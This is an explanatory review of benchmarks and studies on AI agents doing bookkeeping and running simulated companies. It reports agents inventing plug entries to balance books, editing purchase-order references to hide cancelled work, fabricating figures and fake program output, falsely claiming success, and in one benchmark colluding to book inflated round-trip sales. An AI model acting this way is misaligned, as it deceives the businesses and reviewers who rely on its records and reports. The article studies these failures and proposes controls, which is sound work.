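Agents also create records without a business reason even when they have no gap to close. Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, describe a run in which an agent using GPT-5.5 had to handle customer orders and buy any missing goods. The agent worked out that the company should accept only one order and could fill it from existing stock. It created a purchase order anyway, writing that this was "not strictly necessary, but being explicit is important." The unneeded order made the run fail several checks, so it is hard to see what the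 agent could have gained. Agents may also make some false accounting entries with nothing to gain from them.

Penrose's report claimed that a human accountant would never do what the agents did, but commenters on frontpage disagreed. One said it was very common, though not acceptable, for bookkeepers to create transactions to reconcile the books, and another noted that such entries are called plugs. Neither gave figures, but the Defense Department's 36,000 forced adjustments in one quarter are evidence that organizations run by people do this on a large scale.

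Another commenter concluded that companies should improve their checks and not give up on AI, since dishonest accountants use the same tricks. Somebody replied that a company can take action against a person, while a computer can never meaningfully be held responsible. A third view was that honest companies should avoid any system that invents transactions to reconcile the books. The comparison with people is a good argument for better checks, but it doesn't offer much reassurance about agents. A bookkeeper can usually say which entries are plugs, and a manager who forbids plugs can reasonably expect the bookkeeper to remember the rule next month. An agent can write convincing descriptions for hundreds of false entries almost as easily as for one.

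### Requiring a document for every entry

One remedy is for the harness to reject any entry that lacks evidence. The agent would have to cite a document it can read but not change, such as a line from the bank's records, a Stripe payout or a supplier's invoice. The harness would check the entry's amount, date and name against the document, and track how much of each document's amount earlier entries had used.

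In the $100 example, the bank shows one deposit from the customer, which supports the first receipt but not the duplicate. The harness would therefore reject the duplicate when the bookkeeper tried to post it, and the gap would never arise. If the duplicate had entered the books some other way, the rule would still block most of the false fixes. The plug has no supporting document, the February deposit already supports an earlier receipt, and the office supplier's payment has neither an invoice nor a bank line. The correct fix would pass if the agent cited the two receipts and the single deposit.

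Some legitimate entries, such as depreciation and accruals for bills that haven't arrived, have no outside document. An agent could disguise a balancing figure as an estimated bill, so a person should approve large estimates and compare them with the bills when they come. A document also doesn't settle how to classify a cost, since the same Vercel invoice would support an entry under hosting or software subscriptions. Requiring documents would therefore do more to prevent invented transactions than misclassifications.

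The agent must not be able to alter the evidence used to check its work. If it can upload invoices to the same folder that the harness checks, it can invent an invoice to support an invented entry. It may also be able to change the links between records. In another run that Rana and Ivanov describe, an agent using GLM-5.1 cancelled two manufacturing orders and created new ones. The purchase orders for the parts still referred to the cancelled orders, so the agent set out to change the references. A reviewer who saw only the edited references would think the parts had been ordered for the new work from the start.

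### Recomputing totals from protected records

Rana and Ivanov's ERP-Bench is a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used open-source enterprise resource planning (ERP) system. Many companies use ERP software to run sales, purchasing, stock and accounts. In most tasks, the agent must fill customer orders while spending as little as possible. The tasks do not involve closing the books, but they raise a similar problem, because the agent can edit the prices from which a careless grader would calculate its spending. Rana and Ivanov designed the benchmark with this problem in mind.

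An order for 11 office panels at $278.72 each costs $3,065.92, but an agent could enter a price of $1 and appear to have spent $11. To prevent this, the grader calculates spending by multiplying the quantity on the order by the supplier's price for that quantity, taken from a separate list. It also fails the order if the typed price differs from the listed price by more than a few cents. An agent that breaks any such requirement can earn no more than 25 of the 100 points.

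Other checks require each purchase order to list the customer orders it serves, with consistent quantities. They also require that posted invoices belong to the right customer and that agents leave unrelated records alone. In bookkeeping, a similar check for changes to unrelated records would detect an agent that altered an old transaction to make a new total agree.

Agents made 16,159 attempts at the tasks. No attempt met all the requirements and also beat the best solution that Rana and Ivanov had calculated in advance, whether by spending less or in some other way. So editing prices never produced an impossibly good result, although some agents may have tried it and failed. Across the ten combinations of model and harness that finished the full set of tasks, agents met all the requirements in only 25.9% of attempts.

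A company that adopts checks this strict should expect the agent to fail them often, especially at first. If the agent still can't proceed until it passes, the stricter checks could make it more likely to invent entries. The agent needs a legitimate place to record differences it can't explain, such as a suspense account with limits on how much it can hold and for how long.

Accounting software could apply the same principle to most of the large balances. It could recalculate card sales from Stripe's charges, wages from the payroll service's records, and cash movements from the bank's list, then compare the results with the ledger. In the $100 example, recalculated customer receipts would be $100 below the ledger, even after a plug had made the cash balance match the bank's. The agent would therefore have to get the receipts right as well as the cash balance.

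### Tracing each figure to its source

A checker can look at where an agent got a total instead of recalculating it. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* for 108 professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, to find out whether an agent that produced the right answer had done the work. The tasks cover 11 fields, including finance and medicine, but none of the results concern month-end closes.

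The method uses the correct answer, which the agent never saw, to pick out the important figures in the agent's output, then searches the record of the run for each one. If a correct figure appears only in text that the agent typed, and not in the output of a command it ran or in a file or instruction it read, the agent may have made the figure up. In unclear cases, a language model votes three times on whether the agent is at fault, and the method faults the agent only if a majority of the votes support that finding. It does not fault the agent if the task allowed the agent to give the answer directly.

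The benchmark's grader could not be rerun offline on eleven tasks, so the comparison covers 97. The method labels a run "gamed" if the agent fabricated an answer or copied one it should have calculated. Some runs get no verdict, mostly because the agent left no output with figures to trace.

| Model | Gamed runs, out of 97 | Runs with no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 (6.2%) | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 (10.3%) | 12 |
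| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13 (13.4%) | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 (14.4%) | 8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25 (25.8%) | 28 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 38 (39.2%) | 7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 42 (43.3%) | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 (50.5%) | 3 |

Two models can score about equally well and still differ greatly in how often their answers have no visible basis, so greater capability may not stop models from making things up. Opus 5 passed 22 of the tasks in this comparison and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 21, but the method flagged one of Opus 5's passes and ten of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The newer Claude models had slightly lower rates than the older ones, but the differences are too small to establish a trend.

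Sediqin and colleagues manually checked all 63 gamed verdicts for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol and agreed with every one. In one case, which resembles a fabricated ledger entry, the agent admitted that it could not run the program the task required and had built the results by hand to look like that program's output. The researchers point out that a gamed verdict means they could not trace a computation, and doesn't show that the agent intended to cheat. An agent might have worked out a figure correctly without running any code. That would still be a problem in bookkeeping, because a reviewer needs to be able to trace even a correct figure.

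The method rarely flags an inserted answer when code has written it, which matters a great deal for bookkeeping. To test the method, the researchers inserted correct answers into runs it had previously cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 inserted answers that had no source in the run, but only 2 of 45 that code had written. If an agent types a made-up number into a script and runs the script, the number appears in the output and looks like the result of a calculation.

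Agents often post journal entries by running code. A script that records an invented $100 payment could print "posted $100.00", and the method would probably accept that output as the source of the amount. A version for bookkeeping would have to trace each amount through the code to a bank line or an invoice that the agent could not have written. It would also have to do this for every entry, because a company closing its books has no answer key to show which figures matter.

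An agent's report that it has finished is not good evidence either. Sediqin and colleagues checked each claim of success by grading the work again. Among the first five models tested, confirmed false claims ranged from 17 of 97 runs for Opus 5 to 55 for Sonnet 4.6, although about half of Sonnet's were overstatements with no concrete defect in the work. Three models tested later did much better, with between 4 and 13, but a manager still shouldn't accept "reconciliation complete" without looking at the entries.

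A company can test its own controls in a similar way by planting an error. It could copy March's books, enter a $100 customer receipt twice, and ask the agent to close the month. The agent might find the duplicate, move the $100 difference to a suspense account, or invent a transaction to offset it. The final cash balance could be the same in all three cases, so the company would have to check the entries the agent made.

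## EnterpriseArena: running a simulated company's finances for years

EnterpriseArena, a benchmark released in March 2026, makes an agent the chief financial officer of a simulated consumer lender for up to 132 months, or eleven years. The simulator keeps accurate records, so the agent cannot post a false entry, but it can still fail to read them. In one published run, the agent described the company's cash as healthy a month before the money ran out.

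### What the agent can do each month

The company starts with $15 million in cash, no debt and 5,000 borrowers with an average loan of $10,000. Interest rates and stock market conditions follow real history from January 2015 to December 2025, with the dates removed. Profit margins, customer growth and loan collections also vary randomly from month to month.

The agent has four tools, which let it check the bank balance, open financial documents such as the income statement and general ledger, look up market data, and run a cash forecast. The harness limits the number of calls per month, and each call takes $5,000 off the final score. The harness also clears the conversation every month, so the agent has to save notes to remember anything. Saving notes doesn't count toward the limit, and the harness shows the agent its five most recent notes.

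The agent ends each month with exactly one of three actions: asking for funding, closing the books or passing. Funding requests can fail. Each successful sale of new shares multiplies the next sale's chance of success by 0.75, and lenders become less willing to lend as the company's debt grows. A successful request brings in 70% to 100% of the amount asked for, one to six months later.

If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. A company that survives all 132 months scores

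5 × revenue in the last twelve months + cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls.

The scoring formula does not subtract debt. A $10 million loan adds $10 million to the score if the company still has the cash at the end, whereas an accountant would also record an equal liability. Two finance professionals who played the simulation had an average score of $152.2 million, of which $136.7 million was cash, after raising $207.1 million from investors and lenders. A high score therefore shows mainly that the player raised a lot of money and kept much of it, so whether the company survived is more informative than its score.

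### Survival and scores

| Player | Runs survived | Average months | Average score ($ million) | Tool calls per month | Closings, as a share of monthly actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 100% | 131 | 152.2 | 0.2 | 94.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 | 78.8 | 2.2 | 28.1% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 69 | 29.2 | 3.3 | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 96 | 26.1 | 1.2 | 10.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 63 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 26.4% |
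| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 68 | 16.1 | 1.4 | 17.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 | 16.0 | 3.9 | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0% | 50 | 0 | 1.5 | 20.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | 50 | 0 | 0.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 43 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | 43 | 0 | 4.8 | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 38 | 0 | 4.6 | 6.9% |

The researchers report that 16% of the agents' runs survived, though the exact figure is slightly uncertain. They describe the results as averages of five runs, but five runs can't produce Gemini's 50% survival rate, and its averages are consistent with two runs. If Gemini had only two runs, nine of 52 runs survived, or 17%. A later version of the paper, *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, extends the test to 23 models and four agent frameworks and reports a similar rate, 15.4%.

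The most surprising result is that Qwen3.5-9B survived four of its five runs, while the 397-billion-parameter model from the same family survived one of five. This is weak evidence that the smaller model is better. If the two models were equally good and five of their ten runs survived, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

The human professionals closed the books in almost every month, and the researchers credit this habit with keeping them aware of the company's position. That is plausible, but the agents' results don't isolate the effect of closing. Claude Haiku 4.5 closed nearly as often as Qwen3.5-9B but survived a quarter as often, while Mistral-Small closed in a fifth of its months and never survived. The professionals also raised money early and had more than $150 million within about 20 months. With ten times the cash they started with, they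 didn't need to check the balance as often, and they made fewer tool calls per month than any of the agents.

### A run that ended on old figures

In one run, GPT-5.4 began with a careful analysis and then stopped updating it. In month 0 it made nine tool calls, five of them to financial documents. It calculated from the cash flow statement that the company had lent $65.9 million over the past year and received $13.8 million in repayments, a net outflow of $52.1 million. It concluded that the company had to slow its growth or raise new capital to survive.

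The agent then ran a 12-month forecast. It had noticed that the forecast assumed a 6% lending rate, while the two market yields it had looked up were 0.55% and 1.50%, but it did not change the assumption. The forecast showed cash rising from $15 million to $30.6 million, so the agent dropped its earlier concern and passed.

This decision looked good for two years, and cash reached $40.3 million in month 24. But the forecast showed cash rising because the company would collect old loans faster than it made new ones, and a lender that shrinks this way loses future interest income. The loan records would have helped the agent judge how long cash could keep rising.

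In months 1 to 26 the agent made only 11 tool calls, seven for the bank balance and four for the forecast. It opened no financial documents, looked up no market data, closed no books and passed every time. According to the trace, it used no tools in 15 of those months. That leaves 11 months for 11 calls, or one per month, but the trace also describes two calls in month 5, so at least one of the figures must be slightly off. Even so, the agent was clearly not checking much.

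By month 27, cash had fallen to $34.4 million. The agent made no tool calls and passed again, writing that cash was "still very high at $37.4M", which was the previous month's figure, and that it saw no risk to survival. Cash dropped to $1.9 million in month 34 and recovered to about $15 million by month 52. The agent made no tool calls in the last eleven months.

| Month | Cash in the trace | Cash according to the agent |
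|---|---|---|
| 27 | $34.4 million | $37.4 million |
| 54 | $13.9 million | $14.8 million |
| 57 | $6.3 million | $10.66 million |
| 58 | $0.55 million | $6.3 million |
| 59 | Below zero, run ends | |

The researchers describe the $10.66 million in month 57 as two months old, but their sequence of balances fits a lag of one month, as in the other rows. The agent must have received these figures from the harness or its own notes, because it wasn't calling any tools. The trace may list each balance after the month's action, in which case the agent was quoting the opening balance, the latest figure it had, and "stale" is slightly harsh.

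Using a month-old cash figure need not ruin a company. Real finance chiefs often work with older ones while they wait for a close to finish. The agent's more serious mistake was to treat each balance as fixed and ignore that cash was falling. Cash fell by more than $4 million between months 56 and 57. In month 58, the agent could have seen that the company had less than two months of cash left by comparing even the old figure of $6.3 million with the one before it. But the harness had cleared the conversation, so the agent could make this comparison only if it had saved the earlier figure or looked it up.

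By then, an accurate reading would have come too late to help much. Funding takes from one to six months to arrive, with each whole number of months equally likely, so only a successful request made by month 53 was certain to bring in money by month 59. In month 53, cash was still close to $15 million. A successful request in month 56 had a 50% chance of bringing in money in time, and one in month 58 had a 17% chance.

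Checking the bank balance once a month for the full 132 months would have taken $660,000 off the final score, a small amount by comparison. The tool penalty and the monthly limit may have discouraged the agent from looking, but neither is a good reason to make no calls for eleven months.

### A run with many forecasts and no decision

Qwen3.5-397B failed in almost the opposite way. In the run the researchers traced, it made 100 tool calls in the first 34 months: 46 for market data, 45 for the forecast and nine for the bank balance. It never opened a financial document or closed the books, and it didn't ask for funding until month 34.

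The agent's first forecast also used the 6% lending rate, and the agent concluded that the risk was low. Over the next 17 months it mostly switched between forecasts with loan growth of 0.89% and 2%. In month 18 it moved to 3%, and it kept confirming that choice with new forecasts while the company's loans fell from $29.3 million to $28.3 million and then to $27.48 million. None of the three monthly actions sets the growth rate. The agent seems to have treated changes to a forecast assumption as changes in the company's strategy.

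More forecasts could not correct this, because each one started from the same wrong assumption. The financial documents could have, since they would have shown whether lending was growing. In month 31, after more than half a year of falling cash, the agent lowered its growth assumption to zero but still took no action. It asked for emergency funding in month 33, with $261,000 left, and cash went negative before any money arrived.

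GPT-5.4's agent needed to look more often, while Qwen's needed a rule for when to stop analysing and act. *Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that could provide such a rule, by giving the agent a map of the steps in a task with notes on when to move from one to the next. In the paper's financial example, the map leads from a forecast to a funding request once projected cash falls below a safety buffer, and a note reminds the agent to ask early because the money takes time to arrive. Before each action, an extra call to the same model turns the relevant part of the map into advice, which the agent can ignore. The method ranked first or joint first in 21 of 24 comparisons on six other benchmarks. For cash, a simple rule in the harness might work as well, because the danger is easy to define.

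### Old readings and false entries

In the GPT-5.4 run, the simulator's ledger was right throughout, whereas a plug makes a ledger wrong. In month 58 it showed $0.55 million of cash, and a reconciliation to the bank would have shown no difference. The agent's error was its decision to pass, which leaves no entry for a reviewer to question.

Requiring a source document for every entry would therefore not have helped. The harness would instead need to date every figure it shows the agent and block any decision about cash unless the agent has read the balance that month. A reviewer would also need the agent's reasons for each decision, to check the figures in them against the records as of that date. Both checks are easier than tracing an invented payment, because the correct figure already exists.

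*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation in which agents run an online shop, has a similar case. Sales revenue goes to a wallet after a waiting period, and the agent has to withdraw it to the company's bank account. In 17 of 90 runs the bank account was overdrawn on at least one morning, for a total of 177 mornings. On 66 of those mornings the wallet already held enough to cover the shortfall, but the agent had not moved the money in time. Ten overdrawn mornings in a row end a run, and the agent has to count them itself because no tool reports the number. Ten of the 17 runs ended in bankruptcy.

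Agents running simulated companies can also produce misleading records. *CoffeeBench* (2026), from Sakana AI and the audit firm KPMG AZSA, gave agents running rival coffee businesses a revenue target. In some pairs of models, one agent proposed that the two companies sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so both could record more revenue, and the other accepted. The sales took place and would have had supporting records, but they gave a false picture of the business that rereading the ledger would not have corrected.

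### CEO-Bench: agents that query the records

Newer models have done more with a company's records in a broader simulation. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of a software startup for 500 days, starting with $1 million in cash and no customers. The agents set prices, buy advertising and pay for product development. They can query a 19-table database that includes subscriptions, contracts and a cash ledger. The harness clears the agent's working text every week but keeps a memory file that the agent can edit.

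On day 231 of its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that grouped subscribers by plan and by how long they had been customers. It calculated the share of each group that had recently cancelled, then applied those rates to the next week's renewals to estimate revenue. The rate was about 3% in one group of 680 subscribers and 100% in another of 10,613. On day 469, Claude Fable 5 updated a cash forecast with the previous week's measurements and ran it to the end of the simulation under several assumptions about cancellations. Both forecasts took their main assumptions from the company's recent records, unlike Qwen3.5-397B's forecasts.

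Chen and colleagues also asked agents each week to predict the company's cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, all three of which went bankrupt in every run. This suggests that agents with a poor grasp of their cash are in trouble well before the balance shows it, but the comparison covers only five models, and predicting cash well requires understanding the market as well as keeping up-to-date records.

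Despite the agents' good analysis, 25 of 48 runs across 16 models ended in bankruptcy. Only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 finished any run with more than the starting $1 million, and each also went bankrupt in at least one of its three runs. Fable 5's best result was $12.6 million. A fixed set of rules that used no language model reached $15.8 million, but the researchers had searched for the best settings for those rules, an advantage the agents did not have.

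How closely an agent monitors the company also depends on its harness. When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two harnesses designed for programming, both agents took fewer turns per simulated day and ended with less cash. The researchers suspect that the harnesses' programming-oriented instructions were the cause. GPT-5.4's long silence in EnterpriseArena may also be partly due to its harness, and a company could get different results from the same model in another product.

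### What the simulations leave out

Neither EnterpriseArena nor CEO-Bench tests bookkeeping. In EnterpriseArena the agent closes the books with a single command, with no invoices to match, bank lines to reconcile or accruals to estimate. The professionals' 94% closing rate therefore shows how often they chose the command, not how well they could do a close. CEO-Bench has a cash ledger, but the simulator writes it, and Chen and colleagues report no closes by the agents.

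The scoring has the same limits. AccountingBench compared an agent's books with an accountant's, but neither of these benchmarks does, because their agents keep no books of their own. Whether an agent survives or goes bankrupt therefore doesn't show whether it can reconcile a bank account.

Using the simulator's records also removes a risk that real companies face. If the agent kept the ledger itself, its mistakes could inflate the cash balance and lead it to decide against raising money, even if it checked the ledger every month. To test for this, researchers would have to make the agent rely on its own entries for later decisions, while keeping a correct set of books that it could not see.

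## APEX-Accounting: ten companies at one month-end

An agent in EnterpriseArena could close the books with a single command. APEX-Accounting, a benchmark that Mercor and Ramp released in July 2026, tests the individual steps of a close. In its 160 tasks, agents reconcile accounts, post transactions, accrue costs and explain unusual figures at ten invented companies. Mercor hires professionals to write tests and training data for AI developers. Ramp, whose card and payment records were part of AccountingBench, also sells an AI platform for accountants. Every task starts from books that experts prepared, so the scores measure how well an agent does one part of one month-end close on someone else's ledger.

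### Companies with planted errors

Benchek and colleagues recruited 42 accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience, just over half of whom had worked at one of the four largest accounting firms. The experts gave each company an industry, a list of accounts, and balances from earlier periods. They then froze its records at one month-end. Each company has about 73 files, most of them synthetic. The experts planted contradictions in the files and listed them in a register, along with the traps each task was meant to test.

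| Task type | Tasks | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | 61 | Compares two sources and explains or corrects the differences |
| Schedules and accruals | 45 | Builds supporting schedules and calculates the balances to carry into the close |
| Variance analysis | 28 | Compares results with a budget or an earlier period and explains what changed |
| Data entry | 26 | Posts or updates journal entries, bills and invoices |

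The requests are short. They describe the result the accountant wants but usually don't name the files or explain methods that a competent accountant would know. A typical task needs seven or eight files, which the agent has to find. The agent has 91 tools for reading and editing documents, handling mail, running code and using a simple accounting system.

The agent gives its answer in a message. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, grades the message against a list of equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, which average 13.7 per task. The judge receives the request, the criterion and the final message, but no record of the agent's steps.

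The tasks are deliberately hard. Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidates and kept the ten companies whose hardest tasks produced the lowest scores from three leading models. An agent that scores 50% here might do much better on an ordinary month's work, most of which is routine.

### A law firm's missing $23,500

One published practice task involves Sterling, Marsh & Associates, a fictional Philadelphia law firm closing its books for December 2024. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the benchmark's main page, lists the firm's 90 files, including bank statements, payroll reports and 21 files of invoices from contract attorneys (outside lawyers hired for particular cases).

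Law firms often pay costs on a client's behalf and recover the money later. A cost the firm expects to recover belongs in an asset account, here account 1300, and other costs are ordinary expenses. The agent's task is to compare the firm's list of client advances with the general ledger and check that each cost is in the right account.

The list and the ledger account agree, both showing a balance of zero. The planted error is in a different account. The firm recorded $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees for the Whitfield case as an expense, although under its own documents they belonged in account 1300.

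An agent using Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 first listed the files and read five sheets of the workbook on client advances. It checked the closing balances and opened a summary of the Whitfield settlement, then found the attorneys' bills by looking in the folder of their invoices and searching the ledger for entries on the case. It then wrote a script to check whether the firm had wrongly expensed costs on other cases.

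After 19 turns and 41 tool calls, the agent reported that both balances were zero and that the ledger needed no adjustment. Its only correction was to relabel three other transactions, worth $2,950, in the workbook. It had found the relevant bills but never opened the document that authorized the firm to recover them. According to Benchek and colleagues, it then made a second mistake by treating the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing.

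The agent met 11 of the task's 24 criteria, or 45.8%, even though it missed the error the task was built around. Some criteria cover only the two zero balances and the zero difference between them. An agent can therefore earn part of the score by confirming that two records agree, although a partner at the firm would probably care much more about the $23,500.

### Partial and complete success

Mercor's main measure, the mean criteria score, is the average share of criteria that an agent meets. In the first round, Mercor calculated it from three of the agent's eight attempts at each task. Pass@8 is the share of tasks on which at least one of the eight attempts meets every criterion, and Pass^8 is the share on which all eight do.

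Suppose an agent attempts two tasks eight times each, and each task has ten criteria. On the first task, it meets all ten criteria in four attempts and nine in the other four. On the second, it meets five every time. Its mean criteria score is 72.5%, the average of 95% on the first task and 50% on the second. Its Pass@8 is 50% because it fully solves one of the two tasks at least once. Its Pass^8 is zero because it doesn't fully solve either task every time.

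If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of being fully correct, then over *k* attempts

Pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and Pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ.

With *p* at 50%, Pass@8 would be 99.6% and Pass^8 would be 0.4%. Pass^8 is more useful to a company because a company normally closes each month once. If it ran the agent eight times, someone would still have to work out which attempt was right.

The table gives the July results for nine models, including Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is fully correct.

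| Model | Mean criteria score | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 | Mean score on schedules and accruals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% | 51.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.7% | 4.0% | 14.5% | 0.0% | 31.0% |
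| Grok 4.5 | 40.8% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 30.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 37.0% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 0.0% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.4% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 20.6% |

Fable 5 solved only 20.1% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. If it had the same 9.5% chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 55%. Its successes were therefore concentrated on a minority of tasks, which it got right in roughly half of its attempts. An agent this uneven is hard to supervise, because a reviewer who sees it succeed on one task learns little about how it will do on another.

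Grading errors may also lower the pass rates. Benchek and colleagues compared the judge with the majority view of three experts on 1,687 criteria, and the two agreed on 97.1%. The judge rejected 21 of the 820 criteria that the experts considered met. Mistakes at that rate hardly change an average score, but a single one makes a perfect answer fail. If the mistakes were independent, a perfect answer to a task with 13.7 criteria would pass about 70% of the time, and eight perfect answers would all pass only about 6% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because the judge's mistakes are likely to cluster on ambiguous criteria. Even so, a Pass^8 of 2.6% is not an exact measure of the share of tasks on which the agent is reliable.

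No model fully solved 93 of the 160 tasks in any attempt, which random grading errors can't explain. Most of those tasks are probably too hard for these agents, but some might contain a criterion that is wrong or that the judge always misreads.

Schedules and accruals were the hardest type of task for every model, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally badly on data entry. Penrose's agents had trouble with accruals too. To accrue a bill that hasn't arrived, the agent has to infer from a contract or past payments that the company owes something, then decide how much belongs in the month, with no second balance to check its answer against.

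### Findings that agents drop or contradict

*Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in which an agent correctly identifies a discrepancy early on, then omits it from its final journal entry or contradicts it. Benchek and colleagues examined 74 low-scoring attempts by the top three models and give several examples of agents that had the right documents or figures but still made mistakes.

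Muse Spark 1.1's agent calculated a correct allocation and then changed the weights. Suppose, for example, that a company pays $10,000 of rent and its policy charges 50% to sales, 30% to support and 10% to research, leaving 10% at head office. An agent calculates the right amounts, then sees that the three departments' shares total only 90% and scales them up to 100%. The final entry still balances and total expenses are right, but sales is charged $5,556 instead of $5,000, and head office is charged nothing.

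GPT-5.6 Sol's agent subtracted out-of-order rooms from the number of room-nights over which a hotel spreads its costs, a figure that should have stayed fixed. In a 100-room hotel over a 30-day month, for instance, subtracting five rooms would reduce the room-nights from 3,000 to 2,850 and raise a cost of $20.00 per room-night to $21.05.

Claude Fable 5's agent released $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular use. The release needed the donor's written authorization, but the agent accepted a program director's report instead. A rule that every entry must cite a document might not have stopped this, because the agent had one. The harness would also have to check that the document came from someone with authority to approve the release.

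A language model sorted the 74 failures into categories that accounting experts had helped to define. It classed 53 of them, or 72%, as reasoning failures. In seven of these, the agent forgot or contradicted its own correct earlier result. The agent failed to find the necessary information in ten other attempts and neglected instructions in eight, and the remaining three were planning failures. None of the 74 was mainly due to arithmetic errors or tool misuse.

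The sample includes only low-scoring attempts, and each gets one main label, so the proportions are rough. The main label for the law firm attempt, for example, is incomplete information gathering, although the agent also reasoned badly from the zero balance.

A harness could at least make it harder for an agent to lose track of its findings. It could record the discrepancies the agent reports and reject the final answer until the agent has corrected every one, explained it or referred it to a person. This wouldn't stop an agent from explaining a discrepancy wrongly, but it would give the reviewer a list of points to check.

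### A harness built for accounting

Penrose's team expected a more rigid harness to raise scores in AccountingBench. APEX-Accounting tests a related idea. Its standard harness is a basic loop, but Benchek and colleagues also built a second one with Ramp, modeled on Ramp's internal system.

The Ramp harness blocks a tool call if the agent has already made an identical one, limits the agent to the tools it needs, and checks each request before running it. The agent can also start helper agents, which can read files at the same time, but changes to the records happen one at a time so they don't conflict.

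Across the eight models that ran under both harnesses, the Ramp version raised the mean criteria score by only 1.2 percentage points. Grok 4.5 gained 7.5 points, and without it the average gain was 0.3. Fable 5 scored 0.8 points lower with the Ramp version, although it used helpers in 89% of its attempts.

These results fit the failure categories, since a block on repeated searches doesn't help an agent that has found the right document and misunderstood it. But the comparison only partly tests Penrose's prediction, because the features that Benchek and colleagues list don't include restricting which accounts an agent may use, checking entries against source documents or sending doubtful cases to a person. Kern and colleagues also stress that they did not test Ramp's full accounting product, which adds memory, accounting skills and other controls.

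### What a larger budget buys

Benchek and colleagues ran five models with limits of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. They converted each limit into tokens, the word fragments that developers count when charging for a model's input and output, and assumed that 90% of the tokens would be input. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. With 90% input, a million tokens cost $14, so $1 buys about 71,000 tokens.

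| Model | Tokens for $1 | Gain from $1 to $5 (points) | Gain from $1 to $50 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 71,420 | 30.4 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74,070 | 11.2 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 185,180 | 5.4 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 208,330 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 645,160 | 4.1 | 4.7 |

With a $1 limit, Fable 5 scored 11.8% and earned no credit on 39% of the tasks. With a $50 limit, it scored 55.2%. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 47.2% at $1 and improved little at higher limits.

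Much of this difference comes from the price of tokens. For $10, Fable 5 gets about 714,000 tokens, close to the 645,000 that Muse Spark gets for $1. At these limits, their scores were also nearly the same, with Fable 5 at about 48.5%. But Fable 5 made better use of larger allowances. Under the $50 limit, it finished less than four points ahead and spent an average of $32.36 per attempt, compared with $5.25 for Muse Spark.

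Larger budgets don't improve scores indefinitely. On average, the agents used about 65% of the $50. When Benchek and colleagues tested three of the models with a limit of five million tokens and with no limit, all three scored slightly higher with the limit. The researchers suggest that a visible limit pushes an agent to settle on an answer, while an agent without one keeps exploring after it has found its best answer.

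Under a fixed limit, agents tended to score lower on the tasks where they spent more, even though raising the limit improved scores overall. Benchek and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. The likely reason is that harder tasks take more work and still get lower scores.

Under the $5 limit, each extra dollar Fable 5 spent on a task went with a score about ten points lower. Under the $50 limit, no model showed a clear relationship between spending and score. A hard task can cost more and score lower than an easy one even if raising the limit improves both scores. For example, suppose an agent with a $5 limit spends $1 on an easy task and scores 80%, and spends $5 on a hard one and scores 20%. With a $50 limit, it might spend $2 on the easy task and score 85%, and spend $30 on the hard one and score 45%.

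If the most expensive attempts contain the most mistakes, it would therefore be more useful for a manager to treat unusually high spending as a warning and review those tasks first. Cutting the budget might be the wrong response.

### Newer models and a smaller test

The scores rose within two months. In late September 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first at 61.8%, then Claude Fable 5.1 at 61.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.9%. Fable 5 still had its original 56.4%, so these scores almost certainly come from the same version of the test. The margins of error are about four points, too wide to separate the top two.

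By late November, the highest score on Mercor's page for the benchmark was 71.5%, but the test had changed. It now had 100 tasks with 1,475 criteria, down from 160 tasks with 2,186. The mean score used four attempts per task instead of three, and Mercor says the judge penalizes agents that hedge by giving several answers.

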